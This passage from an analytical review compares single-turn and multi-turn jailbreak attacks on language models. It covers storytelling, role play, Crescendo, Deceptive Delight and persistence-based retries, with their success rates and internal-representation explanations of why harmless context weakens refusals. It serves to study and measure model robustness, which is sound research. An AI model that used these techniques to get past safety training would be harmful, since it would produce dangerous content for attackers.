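The repeated-token method asks a model to repeat one word thousands of times, which can make it leak its training data. It was never a promising way to get hate speech, but its scores of zero are included in the single-turn average. On malware, storytelling in a single message succeeded 73.9% of the time, more often than the multi-turn methods Bad Likert Judge (56.7%) and Crescendo (52.5%). The six single-turn methods averaged 28.3% on malware, so the five other than storytelling must have averaged about 19%.

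Unit 42 warned that its comparison was biased, because it had picked the two multi-turn methods it had found most effective but a broad range of single-turn ones. If we compare only the best two of each kind, the single-turn methods do better. Storytelling and role play succeeded at least 48.5% of the time on each of the five goals, while the two multi-turn methods averaged about 45%.

Deceptive Delight was not among the eight methods, and Unit 42 wrote only five prompts for each, so the storytelling result depends partly on how good those five were. Still, that result makes it more likely that the story accounts for much of Deceptive Delight's success. The later turns probably contribute too, since answers in the original test became more harmful and more detailed at the third turn.

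### The same request in one message or several

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, keeping the request the same and changing only the number of messages. They disguised each request with a simple word code and sent it both as one message and split across several. They ran 382 tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labelled the answers by hand. The requests succeeded 21.0% of the time as one message and 24.1% when split. In a sample of this size, the difference could be due to chance.

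The average does not show the larger differences between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across several messages, and 8.3% worked only as one message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked in several messages also worked in one, and a third of the successful attacks worked only in one. A developer who tests only one format can therefore miss many failures in the other.

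Gibbs and colleagues also found that some models often failed to understand the coded requests. Among the requests that models did understand, the gap grew to about seven points (28.7% against 36.1%). But the models date from early 2024, and the researchers wrote all the messages in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt to each answer.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a large collection of multi-turn test conversations, provides evidence for a bigger effect. Its conversations jailbroke models more often than single messages with the same harmful aims. However, a different automated method produced the single messages, so the two sets differ in more than the number of turns.

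### Why a conversation changes the answer

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) examined models' internal representations to try to explain why these attacks work. The team, which included two of Crescendo's three developers, studied five successful Crescendo conversations using Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and a version of it with extra training against jailbreaks.

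As this model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer. These lists make up its internal state. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the numbers whether a token belonged to a harmful or a harmless answer. On single-turn examples that were not in its training data, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time.

The researchers then kept the final, harmful answer of each conversation fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they included. Much of the answer usually registered as harmful when only the last request preceded it. The harmful share tended to fall as they restored earlier turns, usually most sharply with the first turn they added. It rose again when they replaced the whole conversation with a blunt request for the same content.

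This finding supports part of Unit 42's "attention span" hypothesis, because harmless context can change how a model represents harmful text. But it doesn't support the claim that models run short of capacity, since a single extra turn usually made the biggest difference.

It also concerns a different attack, Crescendo. Bullwinkel and colleagues think Crescendo works because its individual messages lack explicit harmful context, which keeps the model's internal state in a "benign" region. Deceptive Delight names its unsafe topic in the first message, so this explanation may not apply to it. Running the classifier on Deceptive Delight conversations would test this directly.

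In another experiment, the researchers put the entire conversation, including the model's earlier answers, into one user message. The model's internal states were nearly identical to those in the multi-turn version, and it generally still complied. So the content of the conversation matters much more than its division into turns. The researchers note that the single-message version isn't a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the model's answers. In a real conversation, the attacker uses the turns to get the model to write them.

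The researchers also blocked the influence of the model's own earlier answers on the final one. In some conversations this made the final answer register as more harmful, and in others it changed little. These results are mixed evidence for the Crescendo developers' first explanation, that models attend too closely to text they have just written.

Five conversations with two versions of one small model are a narrow basis for a general theory. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier might be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

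The specially trained version had extra training, known as circuit breakers, which disrupts the internal states that accompany harmful answers. Its developers had reported that this training cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary version. An automated judge produced the Crescendo rates, and the researchers found that it did not always match their own definition of success. Even so, the difference between 3.8% and 54.2% is probably too large for the judge's errors to explain. It fits the view of Sun and colleagues that safety training contains too few long conversations.

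### How much of the conversation an attack needs

If the content of a conversation matters more than its form, some of that content may be unnecessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much. They took successful attacks by two automated systems, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model answered afresh. They define an attack's effective horizon, *H*, as the smallest number of final messages that achieves about the same result:

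*H* = min { *k* : *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε }

Here *v* is the judge's score for the original attack, *v*ₖ is the score with only the last *k* messages, and ε is the largest drop in score the researchers allow.

For attacks of three to five turns, the effective horizon averaged 50% to 60% of the original length. It was 51% in the largest sample, which had 111 successful five-turn attacks. For two-turn attacks, it averaged 73% with one system and 68% with the other. Since it can only be 50% or 100% for a two-turn attack, the last message alone must have been enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively.

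These figures may understate the horizon, because a model's answers vary from run to run and each shortened version of an attack is another chance to succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues also stress that an attacker may have needed the early messages to discover the later ones, even if the finished attack works without them. Deceptive Delight, which they did not test, probably depends more on earlier messages than these attacks do, because its second message asks for more detail about a story that exists only in the first exchange.

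Several turns also give an attacker more tries. Many automated attacks retry a refused message or restart the conversation, so a high success rate may reflect persistence. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested this by running five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The smaller budget allowed 10 exchanges and no restarts.

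On OpenAI's GPT-5, the small budget cut the success rate of an attack called X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8%, and that of Chain of Attack from 81.1% to 45.9%. Crescendo's rate barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Persistence therefore explains much of the success of some multi-turn attacks but almost none of Crescendo's. It probably doesn't explain much of Deceptive Delight's success either, because that attack stops after two or three turns and Unit 42 averaged the results of its repeated runs.

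The choice of judge could matter even more. On GPT-4o, an attack called Foot-in-the-Door succeeded 86.8% of the time according to its own judge, but only 17.6% of the time when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree.

With the small budget and all three judges required to agree, *MT-JailBench* found that GPT-5 resisted all five attacks better than GPT-4o did. Crescendo's success rate was 67.3% on GPT-4o and 18.3% on GPT-5. This is good evidence of progress between the two generations, although some of the improvement may come from safeguards around GPT-5 rather than the model itself. *MT-JailBench* has no single-turn versions of its attacks, so it can't show how much the additional turns contribute to their success.

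The studies use different budgets and judges, so the 2026 figures below don't show whether Deceptive Delight would do better or worse today than in 2024.

### Fifteen closed models in May 2026

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which are not available for download. Both work at Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products. They gave each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table shows nine of the models. The single-turn rates for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from the reported gaps between single-turn and multi-turn rates.

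| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A low success rate for single-turn attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist attacks spread over several turns. Single-turn attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4.

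The single-turn prompts and the multi-turn attacks were different sets, so comparing figures across a row can't show that conversation made GPT-5.4 nine times as vulnerable. For example, Amazon's three Nova models did much worse on single prompts than in conversation, but it is unlikely that extra turns made them safer. More likely, the single-turn set included tricks that work unusually well on Nova models. Comparisons down a column are more reliable, since every model faced the same kind of test.

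In those comparisons, the success rate depended far more on the model than on the type of attack. Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, with average success rates ranging from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role play. Within each strategy, the success rates against the most and least resistant models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

Small differences between models are less meaningful. The study counts individual attacks, and each conversation contained almost five on average, so results within a conversation may well be related. If only whole conversations were treated as independent, each model would have a sample of about 97, and the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate of 11.16% would be about 6 percentage points instead of 3. That rate would still be above its single-turn rate, but the data couldn't reliably rank the eight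 of 15 models with multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%.

Cisco's researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were known to work well, so the rates do not estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed. They tested the models without the filters and system prompts a finished product would have. Cisco used its own evaluation process to label which attacks succeeded, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels. Cisco also has a commercial interest. In its summary of the study, it argues that protection has to come from outside the model and mentions AI Defense, its own product for that purpose.

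### Whether reasoning helps

The table lists Grok 4.1 Fast twice because xAI offers it with and without reasoning. When reasoning is on, the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Turning it on cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. The single-turn rate also fell, but by much less.

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) found a similar difference with another multi-turn attack. The attack succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful requests against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before answering. Young treats this as a comparison of two modes of the same model but lists them as separate models, so their training may differ too. The model that ran the attacks was also the main judge of whether they succeeded. It agreed with a second, independent judge 78.8% of the time, so some of its verdicts may be wrong, but not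 enough to explain a gap of 55 points.

Reasoning might help because it lets a model assess where a conversation is heading before it replies. Neither study tested that explanation, and earlier findings conflict on whether reasoning improves safety. Young cites work in which reasoning models became safer with reasoning switched off, and an attack on visible reasoning that cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young suggests that the studies with bad results often used attacks designed to exploit reasoning, while those with good results used general ones. If so, reasoning should help against a general attack such as Deceptive Delight, but it also gives attackers a new target.

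### Newer models

Wei and colleagues ran two automated multi-turn attacks on several models newer than those in Cisco's study, using 159 harmful requests and a limit of five turns. The attacks succeeded 13.8% and 8.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 46.5% and 26.4% of the time on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences between developers' models remain large, as does the effect of persistence. Allowing five more turns after a failure raised the first attack's success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 13.8% to 22.0%.

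Developers' own reports suggest that progress is uneven. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These percentages cover only cyberattacks and do not separate single-turn attacks from multi-turn ones.

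Anthropic reports smaller changes. It says Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns. In its multi-turn tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, but it gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, so results for a model without its usual system prompt may overstate the risk in the finished product.

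An outside study also found that a newer model can be less resistant. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests with two kinds of attack, neither of which is a multi-turn conversation like Deceptive Delight. One repeatedly rewrites a message in response to the model's answers, and the other rephrases it once persuasively. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Across both attacks, the success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

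Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from the persuasive messages, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Fable 5 often gave no reply, which counts as resistance, but the gap was just as wide among the requests that each model answered. Persuasive rephrasing includes role play and hypothetical scenarios, so it resembles Deceptive Delight's story more than the repeated-rewriting attack does. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the rise. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the repeated-rewriting attack also used the newer attacker and its success rate rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%.
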